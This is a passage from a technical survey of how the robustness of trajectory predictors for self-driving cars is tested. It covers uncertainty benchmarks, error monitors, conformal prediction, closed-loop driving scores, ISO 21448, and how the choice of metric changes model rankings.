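One objection to all these tests is that "out-of-distribution" has no agreed boundary, since every new scene differs from the training data in some way. *HetroD* splits a single dataset at random, by location, and by time of day. In the time-of-day split, models are trained on the morning rush and tested on the hour before noon. Those late-morning scenes could count as a different population under a strict definition, but someone using a looser one could say that even two separate American datasets, such as Argoverse 2 and Waymo, sample much the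 same traffic.

Testers can avoid the dispute over what counts as out-of-distribution by stating what varies and in which direction. For example, if a tester reports that AutoBot scores 3.5 in Singapore when trained in Pittsburgh and 2.1 when trained in Singapore, another laboratory can check the result whether or not it regards Singapore as out-of-distribution. *ControlledShifts* aims to standardise tests of this kind. The similarity measure from Westny and colleagues also avoids the dispute by replacing the boundary with a distance, though that distance depends on which scene features their network learned.

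Testing on a named variation, such as a change of city, does not isolate the cause of a failure. Singapore differs from Pittsburgh in its road layouts and drivers' habits as well as in the side of the road people drive on, and *LongComp* criticises earlier splits for mixing many attributes in this way. Its own contexts are more specific but harder to interpret. A network compresses 346 measurements of the target to 16 numbers, and 1,443 measurements of its surroundings to another 16, before the scenes are sorted into groups. If a model fails in one of these groups, an engineer still has to look at the scenes to find out what they have in common. A failure in Singapore is easier to act on, because a developer can collect data there or put off driving there.

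## Recognising failure and keeping the vehicle safe

No developer can collect data from every town, so a vehicle will sometimes meet traffic that its predictor forecasts badly. Every such forecast counts against the predictor under the definitions so far, but two other definitions are less strict. Under the first, a bad forecast is acceptable if the predictor flags it as unreliable, because the vehicle can then slow down or ask a remote operator for help. Under the second, an error counts only if it makes the vehicle drive worse.

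For the definition based on warnings, write U(X) for an uncertainty score that accompanies the forecast in scene X. Suppose the vehicle distrusts a forecast when U(X) exceeds a limit u. The predictor is robust if silent failures are rare:

P(D(f(X), Y) > s and U(X) ≤ u) ≤ δ

Here, s is the largest acceptable error and δ is the largest acceptable share of silent failures. A predictor could meet this condition by flagging every forecast as unreliable, so a useful test must also limit how often the predictor gives a warning.

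### The Shifts benchmark

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should test accuracy under distribution shift and the quality of uncertainty estimates together. A model may stay accurate in an unfamiliar city but fail on a rare scene in a city it was trained on, so knowing which scenes are unfamiliar is not enough to tell which forecasts to trust.

The Shifts motion prediction benchmark contains 600,000 scenes recorded by self-driving cars from the Russian company Yandex. Each scene has five seconds of history and five seconds to predict. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. The shifted scenes in the final test come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, and some include rain or snow.

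The main measure is the error-retention curve. A tester sorts the forecasts by uncertainty, replaces the most uncertain one with the ground truth, recalculates the mean error over all cases, and repeats the last two steps until no forecast is left. The replacement represents a person who takes over in difficult cases and always gets them right. The area under the curve is small if the model makes small errors or if it assigns the highest uncertainty to the forecasts with the largest errors.

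Suppose the constant-velocity formula has final errors of 9, 4, 1, 1 and 0 m for five cars. The 9 m error is for the gently braking car from the recurring example. The table compares two uncertainty scores for these forecasts. One ranks the forecasts correctly by error. The other gives the braking car too little uncertainty and ranks the cars with errors of 4 m and 1 m as more uncertain. The last column is for a different predictor that is off by 2 m for every car.

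| Forecasts replaced | Perfect ranking | Braking car ranked third | Error of 2 m for every car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 m | 3.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 1 | 1.2 m | 2.2 m | 1.6 m |
| 2 | 0.4 m | 2.0 m | 1.2 m |
| 3 | 0.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 4 | 0 m | 0 m | 0.4 m |
| 5 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Area under the curve | 0.66 m | 1.18 m | 1.00 m |

A random ranking of the formula's errors would give an average area of 1.5 m. The errors of the predictor in the last column are all equal, so no uncertainty score could help it, yet it beats the formula with the flawed ranking on area. But if a person can take over in three cases out of five, the formula is better, with a mean error of 0.2 m instead of 0.8 m. The area combines all possible limits u, as *Shifts 2.0* (2022) also notes, but a vehicle on the road has to use one.

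Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that the area under the curve can depend more on forecast accuracy than on the quality of the uncertainty score. They therefore add a measure of how well the score separates acceptable from unacceptable forecasts, and also report its value when the vehicle rejects 5 per cent of them.

*Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) calculates the curve differently, discarding uncertain cases instead of replacing them and averaging over the rest. In the example, removing the 9 m error gives a mean of 1.5 m instead of 1.2 m, so areas under the two versions of the curve are not comparable.

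### Uncertain forecasts and unfamiliar cities

Malinin and colleagues tested a behavioural cloning network (BC) and a Deep Imitative Model (DIM). The table shows results for ensembles of five separately trained networks. The error is the ADE averaged over the predicted paths, weighted by the model's confidence in each.

| Model | Error in Moscow | Error in shifted scenes | Area under the curve | Detection of shifted scenes |
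|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1.03 m | 1.30 m | 0.26 m | 52.1% |
| DIM | 1.42 m | 1.75 m | 0.41 m | 50.9% |

The last column gives the AUROC, a standard measure of detection. It is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

The uncertainty scores were good at finding large errors. Random rankings would have given areas of about 0.54 m for BC and 0.75 m for DIM, roughly twice the measured values. The scores were almost useless for telling Tel Aviv from Moscow, but this matters less to a vehicle that has to decide whether to trust a forecast. Malinin and colleagues suggest that scenes in every city contain a lot of uncertainty, which may hide the effect of the shift.

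A less accurate model can also do better on this test. DIM had a better overall score than BC (56.7 against 65.2, where lower is better), based on the probability each model gave to the recorded path. But BC had the smaller area under the retention curve for that score (10.6 against 15.2). DIM would be the better choice for a vehicle that must act on every forecast, and BC for one that can hand over its uncertain cases.

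### Forecasting the past

Since a vehicle on the road does not yet have the ground truth, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, test the predictor on motion that the vehicle has already observed:

1. They split the observed history into two halves.
2. The trained predictor's encoder, the part that summarises the scene, processes only the first half.
3. An additional network uses that summary to forecast the second half.
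4. They calculate the loss, which is large if the network considered the observed second half improbable.
5. The warning score is the size of the gradient of this loss with respect to the values that enter the network's last layer. It measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in those values.

The method leaves the original predictor unchanged, so its forecasts stay as accurate as before. On Shifts, it reached an AUROC of 71.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for the 2023 paper's method of discarding uncertain cases. A familiar scene would still be rated as more unusual than a shifted one in 29 per cent of random pairs. The loss itself reached only 51 per cent, close to chance, so nearly all the useful information was in the gradient.

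De Vita and colleagues also removed left turns, right turns or fast trajectories from the training data of Argoverse, an earlier version of Argoverse 2, and tried to detect them in the test data. The AUROC was 70 to 79 per cent, but the results varied considerably between runs. Unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of what the method relies on. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to poor training after they removed so much data. A vehicle that treats only large gradients as a warning would miss such scenes, and its developer would need examples of unfamiliar traffic to discover the problem.

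Their strongest results come from a simple driving simulator. They trained the detector on 10,000 collision-free drives and tested it on 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 that ended in a collision, using the score from one second before impact. The AUROC was 99.9 per cent for merging, 96.1 per cent for intersections and 95.8 per cent for roundabouts. Each score took 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute.

One second may be too short for the vehicle to respond. At 10 m/s, an obstacle one second away is 10 m ahead, and the vehicle can stop in 6.25 m if it brakes immediately at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the obstacle is 20 m ahead, but the vehicle needs 25 m to stop with the same braking.

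Half of the test drives ended in a collision, but collisions on real roads are rare. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of the dangerous scenes and raises false alarms in 5 per cent of the others. Only about one alarm in 560 would be genuine. A vehicle that braked hard at every alarm would endanger the drivers behind it.

### Watching the errors over time

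A vehicle can also check its recent forecasts, because it soon observes where the other road users went. A classical method for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In a simple version, eₜ is the latest error, k is slightly more than the usual error, and the monitor calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

It raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold. With k = 1.5 m and a threshold of 2 m, errors of 1, 1, 2.5, 2 and 2.5 m give sums of 0, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.5 m, so the alarm comes at the fifth error. A single error of 3 m among errors of 1 m raises the sum only to 1.5 m and causes no alarm. A lower threshold would detect changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

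A fixed k does not suit traffic well. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that prediction errors often switch between a low and a high level as the driving context changes. If errors of 2 m are normal at busy junctions, the monitor above would raise an alarm at many of them. Guo and Su's monitor identifies the current level and adjusts its thresholds, and they report shorter delays and fewer false alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) also allows for this switching, and its monitor works without anyone specifying in advance what the errors will look like after a change. The paper reports consistent improvements over other monitors on nuScenes, NGSIM and ApolloScape.

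Methods that check forecasts against what happened suit lasting changes such as snowfall. They help less when a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road, because the vehicle can't check a full three-second forecast until three seconds have passed. It can check the first part sooner, but by then the driver ahead is already braking for the pedestrian.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction uses past errors to draw a region around each new forecast that should contain the ground truth with a chosen probability. The developer sets aside n recorded scenes that were not part of the training data, calculates the predictor's error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure rate α, let q be the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in this list, rounded up. For a new scene,

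P(D(f(X), Y) ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 scenes and α = 0.2, q is the 80th smallest error. The guarantee holds even for a poor predictor, but q is larger.

The proof assumes that the new scene and the 99 calibration scenes are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. They are exchangeable if a developer draws them all independently from one population. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the 80 smallest with a probability of at least 80 per cent.

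A distribution shift breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, one car in ten brakes in the first town and four in ten brake in the second. This time, the formula's forecast is off by up to 1 m for steady cars and by 9 m for braking ones. If the developer calibrates in the first town, q will almost certainly be below 1 m, and the region will contain about 80 per cent of cars there. In the second town it will contain only about 53 per cent, because it excludes every braking car and some steady ones.

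Recalibrating with scenes from the second town would restore the guarantee, but q would then be 9 m, and few planners could use a region that large around every car.

The guarantee also holds only on average over scenes. Even in the first town, the region never contains a braking car, and those are the cars a planner most needs to be warned about. A planner that uses the regions may also cause a shift itself, because other drivers react to how the vehicle moves.

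### Recovering from an unfamiliar scene

A warning helps only if the vehicle can then do something safer. Wang and colleagues recommend that a deployed system detect a shift, assess its severity, and switch to a fallback strategy if necessary. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) tests both detection and recovery in CARNOVEL, a benchmark that uses the CARLA driving simulator. The models learn from an automated driver in one simulated town, then face hills, roundabouts and turns that are not right-angled, none of which they met in training.

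The detection score is the correlation between a model's uncertainty and its later infractions, such as traffic violations and collisions. The recovery score is the percentage of successful manoeuvres in new scenes where methods that ignore uncertainty fail.

Filos and colleagues' method, robust imitative planning (RIP), trains several networks to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given plan. The estimates should be similar in a familiar scene, so a large variance between them serves as a warning that the scene may be unfamiliar. The invented log-likelihoods below show how RIP can also use this disagreement to choose a plan. Higher values mean that a network estimates the plan to be more likely.

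| Plan at a roundabout | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight across | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 |
| Follow the curve slowly | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

A vehicle that chooses the plan with the highest average value across the networks drives straight across. If it instead chooses the plan whose lowest value is highest, it follows the curve, because one network assigns a very low probability to driving straight.

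These were the success rates in CARNOVEL, where DIM relies on a single network:

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| RIP, highest value | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| RIP, average | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| RIP, lowest value | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Having several networks was not enough by itself. The version that relied on the most optimistic network did worse than DIM on turns and roundabouts. The averaging version completed more of the unusual turns than DIM but committed more infractions per kilometre, though both figures are highly uncertain. Even the best version failed at more than half of the roundabouts.

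Filos and colleagues also collected 50 scenes per method that led to a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. The variance between RIP's networks was a useful warning sign, but DIM's likelihood was not. RIP could therefore detect some situations that it could not handle. A further version requests a demonstration from an expert driver when the variance exceeds a limit, and trains on it. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but Filos and colleagues warn that it tends to lose what it learned earlier.

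CARNOVEL tests systems that plan their own vehicle's path, assuming that the vehicle's exact position is known. The results may not apply to a model that forecasts the movement of other road users, who have their own goals.

### When a 3 m error matters

The definition based on driving quality disregards the forecast itself. Write C for the cost of a drive, which might combine collisions, delay and discomfort, and π for the planner. The quantity of interest is

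J(f, π) = E[C(drive with predictor f and planner π)]

and the predictor is robust if J stays within a stated tolerance as conditions change.

Suppose the self-driving vehicle travels at 10 m/s and must stop behind a braking car. The planner leaves a 2 m gap. In the table, all distances are from the vehicle's current position to where the other car will be in three seconds.

| Other car | Actual position | Forecast | Error | Consequence |
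|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has passed in the opposite direction | 30 m behind | 33 m behind | 3 m | None |
| Is stopping ahead | 20 m ahead | 17 m ahead | 3 m | The vehicle plans to stop 5 m short of the car |
| Is stopping ahead | 20 m ahead | 23 m ahead | 3 m | The planned stopping point is 1 m inside the car |

A 3 m prediction error is harmless behind the vehicle but can cause a collision in its path. The direction of the error also matters. If the error is in the vehicle's path, later forecasts will probably correct the plan, though the vehicle may have to brake harder.

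Displacement error and collision rate can change in opposite directions. In one of the *ControlledShifts* tests, three of the four models had larger displacement errors but lower collision rates on the shifted scenes.

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, propose giving more weight to errors that would affect the vehicle's plan. They first use recorded drives to learn a cost function for planning, with terms for progress towards the goal, control effort and closeness to other vehicles. They then measure how strongly the cost responds to a small change in each forecast position. This sensitivity g determines the weight of the error. In one version,

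weighted error = D · (1 + max(0, g − g_Y))

where g is the sensitivity for the forecast and g_Y the sensitivity for the path that the agent really took.

In one example, two vehicles approach each other head-on. Two forecasts have the same displacement error, but one veers into the self-driving vehicle's path and the other veers away from it. Their sensitivities are 0.90 and 0.21 respectively, compared with 0.57 for the true path. The formula therefore gives the dangerous error a weight of 1.33 and the harmless one a weight of 1.

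The measure may give too little weight to forecasts of a direct collision. In this example, the cost of closeness is a bell-shaped curve centred on the other vehicle, and its slope is zero at the peak. A forecast that placed both vehicles at exactly the same point might therefore add little to the weight. The method also still uses recordings, in which nobody reacts to what the self-driving vehicle does.

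### Letting the vehicle drive

Closed-loop tests include those reactions. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight predictors, each with two different planners, in SUMMIT, a simulator of dense traffic. The predictors ranged from a constant-velocity model to the neural networks HiVT and LaneGCN. The RVO planner assumes the forecasts are correct and looks only a short time ahead, while DESPOT allows for uncertainty and other agents' reactions.

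They trained the learned predictors on recordings from the simulator itself, so unfamiliar traffic could not explain a difference between results on recordings and results from driving. They ran 50 drives per predictor in each experiment. The driving score was the mean of safety (how rarely the vehicle came within 1 m of another agent), average speed and smoothness.

A predictor's ADE on recorded traffic did not correlate significantly with how well the vehicle drove. With the DESPOT planner, the vehicle even tended to drive better when the predictor had larger errors, although Tran and colleagues reject this relationship as statistically unreliable. When they measured ADE during the simulated drives, lower error correlated with better driving for both planners.

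They attribute this to what they call the dynamics gap. A predictor influences how the vehicle drives, other road users respond to it, and the predictor then has to forecast those responses. In a recording, the other road users do the same thing whatever the predictor outputs.

Driving quality is expected to fall as prediction error rises. The next table shows how much closer the correlation between the two came to this pattern when Tran and colleagues accounted for each factor.

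| Factor | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring error during the drive | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Scoring the best of several paths | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Counting only agents that may affect the plan | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Including partly hidden agents | −0.22 | 0.16 |
| Total gap | 1.00 | 1.65 |

If the total is the distance from a perfect correlation of −1, the correlation for recorded ADE was about 0 for the RVO planner and +0.65 for DESPOT. Measuring error during the drive changed these to about −0.77 and −0.51. With eight predictors, a correlation must be at least about 0.71 in size to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the evidence is much stronger for RVO than for DESPOT.

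Counting only the relevant agents made little difference. This suggests that weighting errors by their effect on the plan, as Ivanovic and Pavone propose, would correct only a small part of the mismatch if the errors were still measured on recordings. The test is indirect, though, because selecting relevant agents is cruder than weighting every error.

Tran and colleagues also measured how consistent a forecast stayed when the input moved forward by one time step. This consistency correlated only weakly with driving performance. Consistency across time steps differs from consistency under noise, because each step adds real information, but the result is still a reason not to treat consistent forecasts as evidence of safe driving.

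### Slow forecasts

An accurate forecast may arrive too late to be useful. Tran and colleagues tested this by slowing the simulated traffic to give the predictors more computing time. The table gives some of their driving scores with DESPOT, where higher is better.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Real-time traffic | Traffic 10 times slower | Traffic 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
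| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

Constant velocity scored best of the eight predictors in real time. HiVT scored far below it in real time but nearly matched it when the traffic ran thirty times slower, which suggests that HiVT's slowness caused most of the gap. The DESPOT planner needs many forecasts to compare possible plans, so it can consider fewer plans when the predictor is slow.

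The result shows that the definition of the test should include computing time. Doubling a model's size to make it more accurate in unfamiliar towns may slow it enough to make the vehicle drive worse there. The result doesn't mean that constant velocity is a good predictor for real roads. The planners controlled only the vehicle's speed, each route was 50 m long, and the simulator supplied perfect perception. Faster computers would also help the neural networks more than the simple formulas.

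### Is it the predictor or the planner?

A driving score measures the predictor and planner together. A planner that never exceeds walking pace and stops whenever another road user comes within 10 m will rarely hit anything, even if the predictor forecasts that every car will stand still. A system can therefore get a good safety score with a very weak predictor, which may cause collisions when used with a faster planner. In Tran and colleagues' study, even the factors that linked prediction error to driving quality differed in size between the two planners.

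Ivanovic and Pavone object to an earlier measure that compares the output of one particular neural planner with and without detection errors. If the score gets worse, a developer cannot tell whether the detector or the planner is at fault. The measure may also favour models whose output suits that planner. They instead use a planning cost function, which many different planners could minimise. This reduces the dependence on a particular planner but does not remove it, because somebody still has to choose the function's terms.

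Testers can include speed in the driving score to identify planners that drive very slowly, and can test each predictor with several planners to see whether a result depends on one of them. They can also report the prediction error measured during the drive alongside the score, so that readers can still identify a weak predictor.

How serious the objection is depends on the purpose of the test. Someone comparing predictors for general use needs results that hold across planners. A company deploying a vehicle will use one predictor with one planner, so it needs their combined score. It would have to repeat the test after changing either part.

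### Failures without a fault

The international standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faulty electrical and electronic systems. In ISO 21448, a "functional insufficiency" is a weakness in a system's specification or performance, and a "triggering condition" is a circumstance on the road that turns this weakness into hazardous behaviour.

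Suppose a tow truck pulls a pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The perception software measures the pickup's heading correctly, but the predictor forecasts that the pickup will drive in the direction it faces and leave the lane. The autonomous vehicle then moves into the space that the pickup is about to occupy. The functional insufficiency is the predictor's reliance on heading, and the triggering condition is the unusual tow.

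This is a failure on a rare scene, provided that the predictor's input includes the tow truck. Sensor noise did not cause it, because the measurements are right. If the uncertainty score is low, it is also a silent failure. It becomes a hazard only because the planner acts on the forecast, since the same error about a pickup on the other side of a barrier would do no harm.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers should make the known hazardous ones safe enough, for example by improving the system, restricting where it may operate or handing control to a person. They should also search for unknown hazardous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard's criterion for an insufficiency is the hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, which is closer to the driving cost J than to any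 score for the forecast alone. It sets no limit on displacement error.

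## How the choice of score changes the ranking

A developer who sets such a limit must decide whether it applies to the average error over all scenes or only to the error in the worst few, and whether it applies to the error itself or to its growth under harder conditions. Each decision can change which of two models counts as more robust, even if both are tested on the same scenes.

### Three shifts from one dataset

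Navarro and colleagues built *ControlledShifts* from about 45,000 scenes of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They create a distribution shift with two functions. A characterisation function describes each scene, for example by a number, and a splitting function uses that description to select the scenes to withhold for the test. They use about 70 per cent of the scenes for training, another 15 per cent of the same kind to measure the error on familiar scenes, and the withheld 15 per cent to measure the error under the shift.

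- For the crowding shift, the description is the number of agents that the *Causal Agents* annotators did not mark as relevant. The withheld scenes have the most such agents, and the test deletes them from the input.
- For the safety shift, it is a danger score adapted from *SafeShift* and recalculated from the self-driving vehicle's point of view.
- For the road-layout shift, an algorithm turns each map into a graph, summarises the graph's shape and sorts the scenes into ten clusters. The test uses the clusters that stand most clearly apart, which are mostly long, straight corridors.

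A fourth, uniform split divides the scenes at random. Navarro and colleagues trained AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and a reduced version of MTR on each split. They also trained a small "naive" network that receives the vehicle's own past track but no map or information about other agents.

Deleting other agents does not change the naive network's predictions, yet its final error rose by 12 per cent under the crowding shift. The crowded scenes must therefore be inherently harder for it. The other four models' errors rose by 21 to 27 per cent, and some of that increase probably has the same cause.

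### Three criteria, three winners

These results come from the safety shift. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of another agent's recorded path.

| Model | minFDE_6, familiar | minFDE_6, withheld | Growth | Collision rate, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10.96 m | 11.29 m | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| AutoBot | 2.76 m | 3.35 m | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| SceneTransformer | 3.83 m | 4.14 m | 8.1% | 7.8% |
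| Wayformer | 2.11 m | 2.36 m | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| MTR | 3.19 m | 3.52 m | 10.6% | 7.0% |

The naive model ranks first on relative degradation, Wayformer on final error and AutoBot on collisions. AutoBot's collision rate is the lowest even though it rose by 45 per cent from its value on familiar scenes, the largest increase of any model.

The ranking by growth in error also depends on whether the growth is measured as a percentage or in metres. The percentage again favours the less accurate model, here the naive one, but Wayformer's error grew the least in metres, by 0.24 m compared with 0.33 m for the naive model.

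A planner could hardly use a forecast that is 11 m off, so the naive model's win means little. The naive model also beat Wayformer, SceneTransformer and MTR on collision rate, but that score needs careful interpretation too, because a badly wrong path may miss every other road user just by leading somewhere empty.

### Quality and stability

Navarro and colleagues combine their results into two scores. Both use the ratio

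ρ = (error of the reference) / (error of the model)

which is above 1 if the model does better than the reference. For each shift, they calculate

score = mean over five metrics of √(ρ_familiar · ρ_withheld)

and then average the result over the three shifts. The five metrics are minADE_6, minFDE_6, Brier-minFDE, miss rate and collision rate. For the *quality* score, the reference is the naive model on the same scenes. For the *stability* score, it is the model's own error when trained and tested on the uniform split.

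For example, in the safety shift, the naive model's final errors are 3.97 times AutoBot's on familiar scenes and 3.37 times AutoBot's on withheld ones, which gives AutoBot a quality of 3.66. AutoBot's errors under the uniform split were 2.52 and 2.50 m, so its stability ratios are 0.91 and 0.75, which combine to 0.83.

Averaging the published scores gives the following table. The last two columns leave out the road-layout shift.

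| Model | Quality | Stability | Quality, two shifts | Stability, two shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.946 | 3.18 | 0.975 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.843 | 2.37 | 0.806 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.990 | 2.44 | 0.980 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.971 | 1.92 | 0.966 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.034 | 1.00 | 0.954 |

Over all three shifts, the two rankings are nearly reversed. This does not follow from the formulas, since one model could lead on both scores. Navarro and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that the scores capture complementary aspects of robustness. A plausible reason for it is that Wayformer and AutoBot rely on the map and the other agents for their accuracy, so their accuracy can fall further when these become unfamiliar than that of the naive model, which uses neither.

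However, the reversal depends on a single shift, the road layouts. Without it, the naive model falls from first to fourth on stability, and Wayformer and MTR take the top two places on both scores. The rank correlation between quality and stability, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, rises from −0.8 to 0.6.

The naive model's stability score on the road layouts was 1.194, which would mean that the shift improved its performance. Its final error was 8.04 m on familiar layouts and 7.68 m on withheld ones, compared with 10.56 m and 10.69 m under the uniform split. A model that can only extrapolate does better in straight corridors, so the score is high partly because the scenes were easier.

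Easier scenes cannot explain most of the difference, because the familiar and withheld parts together contain the same 45,000 scenes as the uniform split, and both parts cannot be easier than the whole. The naive model must have either learned better from this training set or had a luckier training run. Wayformer's errors were instead higher, at 2.72 and 2.93 m compared with 2.31 and 2.33 m under the uniform split.

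Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per split and attributed every reported difference to the shift. One run per split is not enough to establish this, because two runs on the same data may also differ. Several runs per split would show whether the stability gaps between MTR, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, all below 0.05, are larger than the variation between runs.

AutoBot's minADE_6 also looks suspicious. Errors grow with time, so the average error is usually well below the final error. For the other four models, it was about a third to two fifths as large. AutoBot's minADE_6 was nearly equal to its minFDE_6, and in the safety shift it was larger, at 3.58 m against 3.35 m. This could happen if its predicted paths had large errors early that later shrank, but a fault in the model's output or in the scoring seems more likely. In the safety shift, AutoBot beat the naive model by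 a factor of 3.66 on final error but only 1.18 on average error, so a fault would make its quality score much too low.

### Changing the reference model

The reference model affects the scale of the quality score and can also change the ranking. The next table repeats the calculation for the safety shift with two metrics, minFDE_6 and collision rate, and two references.

| Reference | Wayformer | AutoBot |
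|---|---|---|
| Naive model | 2.93 | 2.79 |
| Wayformer | 1.00 | 1.47 |

The naive model has a very high final error, so when it is the reference, every other model gets a large ratio on that metric, which then dominates the average. Wayformer has a low final error but is mediocre at avoiding collisions, so collisions carry more weight when it is the reference. Taking the geometric mean over the metrics as well would remove this problem, and AutoBot would score 1.27 times as high as Wayformer whatever the reference.

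Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the reference is hard to choose. They considered a constant-velocity model, which is easy to interpret, but thought it too inaccurate for a meaningful comparison.

### Averages and tails

All the scores so far are averages over scenes. Researchers also have several measures of the tail, meaning the scenes with the largest errors:

- The α-quantile, or value at risk, is the error that a share α of the scenes does not exceed.
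- The tail mean, or conditional value at risk, is the average error over the worst scenes, such as the worst 5 per cent. *GContextFormer* (2025) uses the worst 20 per cent as a measure of "prediction robustness".
- The worst-group error is the highest average error in any group of scenes, where the groups might be manoeuvres or cities.

Suppose two models forecast the same ten cars, the last four of which are turning. Model A has errors of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 9.0 m. Model B has errors of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.5 and 2.7 m.

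| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1.5 m | 1.9 m |
| Miss rate at 2 m | 10% | 30% |
| 90 per cent quantile | 0.8 m | 2.5 m |
| Mean of the worst 20 per cent | 4.9 m | 2.6 m |
| Worst group (turning cars) | 2.85 m | 2.35 m |

Model A is better by the first three measures and worse by the last two. The quantile is a tail measure, but it doesn't reflect the size of the 9 m error because it marks only where the worst tenth of errors begins. If that error were 90 m, the quantile and the miss rate would stay the same.

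The tail mean reflects the size of the largest errors, but it is computed from few cases. In a test of 1,000 scenes, the worst 1 per cent is ten scenes, and one mislabelled track among them could change which model ranks higher. A worst-group error is more stable if the groups are large, but averaging within a group can hide a failure that affects only part of it.

The worst scene also differs from the worst perturbation, which a tester searches for within one scene. Suppose nine cars keep a steady speed and a tenth brakes as in the recurring example. The constant-velocity formula uses positions measured one second apart, each with an error of up to 0.2 m.

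| Input | Mean over ten cars | Worst car |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 m | 9.0 m |
| Worst position errors in each scene | 2.3 m | 10.4 m |

An attack study usually reports the lower left figure, while a study of rare scenes usually reports the upper right one. Both might call their result a worst case. Filtering the tracks could reduce the lower left figure without improving the prediction for the braking car.

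### Predicting rare scenes

Researchers have to decide which scenes belong to the tail before they can improve predictions for them. *CDKFormer* (2025) points out that predicted paths are continuous, so unlike image categories they have no natural boundary between common and rare. In *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors*, Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021) ranked scenes by the error of a Kalman filter and treated those with the largest errors as the tail.

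They then compared several ways of giving these scenes more influence in training. The table shows minFDE for a version of Trajectron++ on the ETH/UCY pedestrian recordings and on nuScenes.

| Training | Pedestrians, all | Pedestrians, hardest 1% | nuScenes, all | nuScenes, hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 m | 0.87 m | 0.32 m | 1.02 m |
| Hard scenes repeated | 0.53 m | 1.22 m | 0.37 m | 1.33 m |
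| Rare scenes given more weight | 0.56 m | 0.76 m | 0.58 m | 1.67 m |
| Contrastive training | 0.32 m | 0.71 m | 0.30 m | 0.85 m |

On the pedestrian data, extra weight cut the error in the hardest scenes by 13 per cent but raised the mean error by 75 per cent. On nuScenes it made both errors worse. Contrastive training pushes the network to represent scenes of similar difficulty in similar ways, so that it can learn what hard scenes have in common. It reduced the error in the hardest scenes on both datasets without raising the mean error.

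The Kalman ranking was a poor guide to which scenes a neural network predicts poorly. On the pedestrian data, the ordinary model's error was 1.07 m in the 3 per cent of scenes ranked hardest, but 0.87 m in the top 1 per cent. *FEND* (2023) therefore selects the tail by the errors of a trained baseline.

The choice of score also changes the reported errors considerably. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also ranks scenes by prediction error, and it reports an error of 2.54 m for the same version of Trajectron++ on the hardest 1 per cent of the pedestrian data. That is about three times the figure from Makansi and colleagues, although both papers give 0.32 m for the whole dataset.

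Choosing the tail by a baseline's errors disadvantages that baseline, because some of its largest errors are due to chance. The same network retrained from a different random start would probably do better on those scenes. To avoid this, a tester can score each model on its own worst scenes. *AMEND* (2024) notes that different models may fail on different scenes, and *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) also sorts each model's errors separately.

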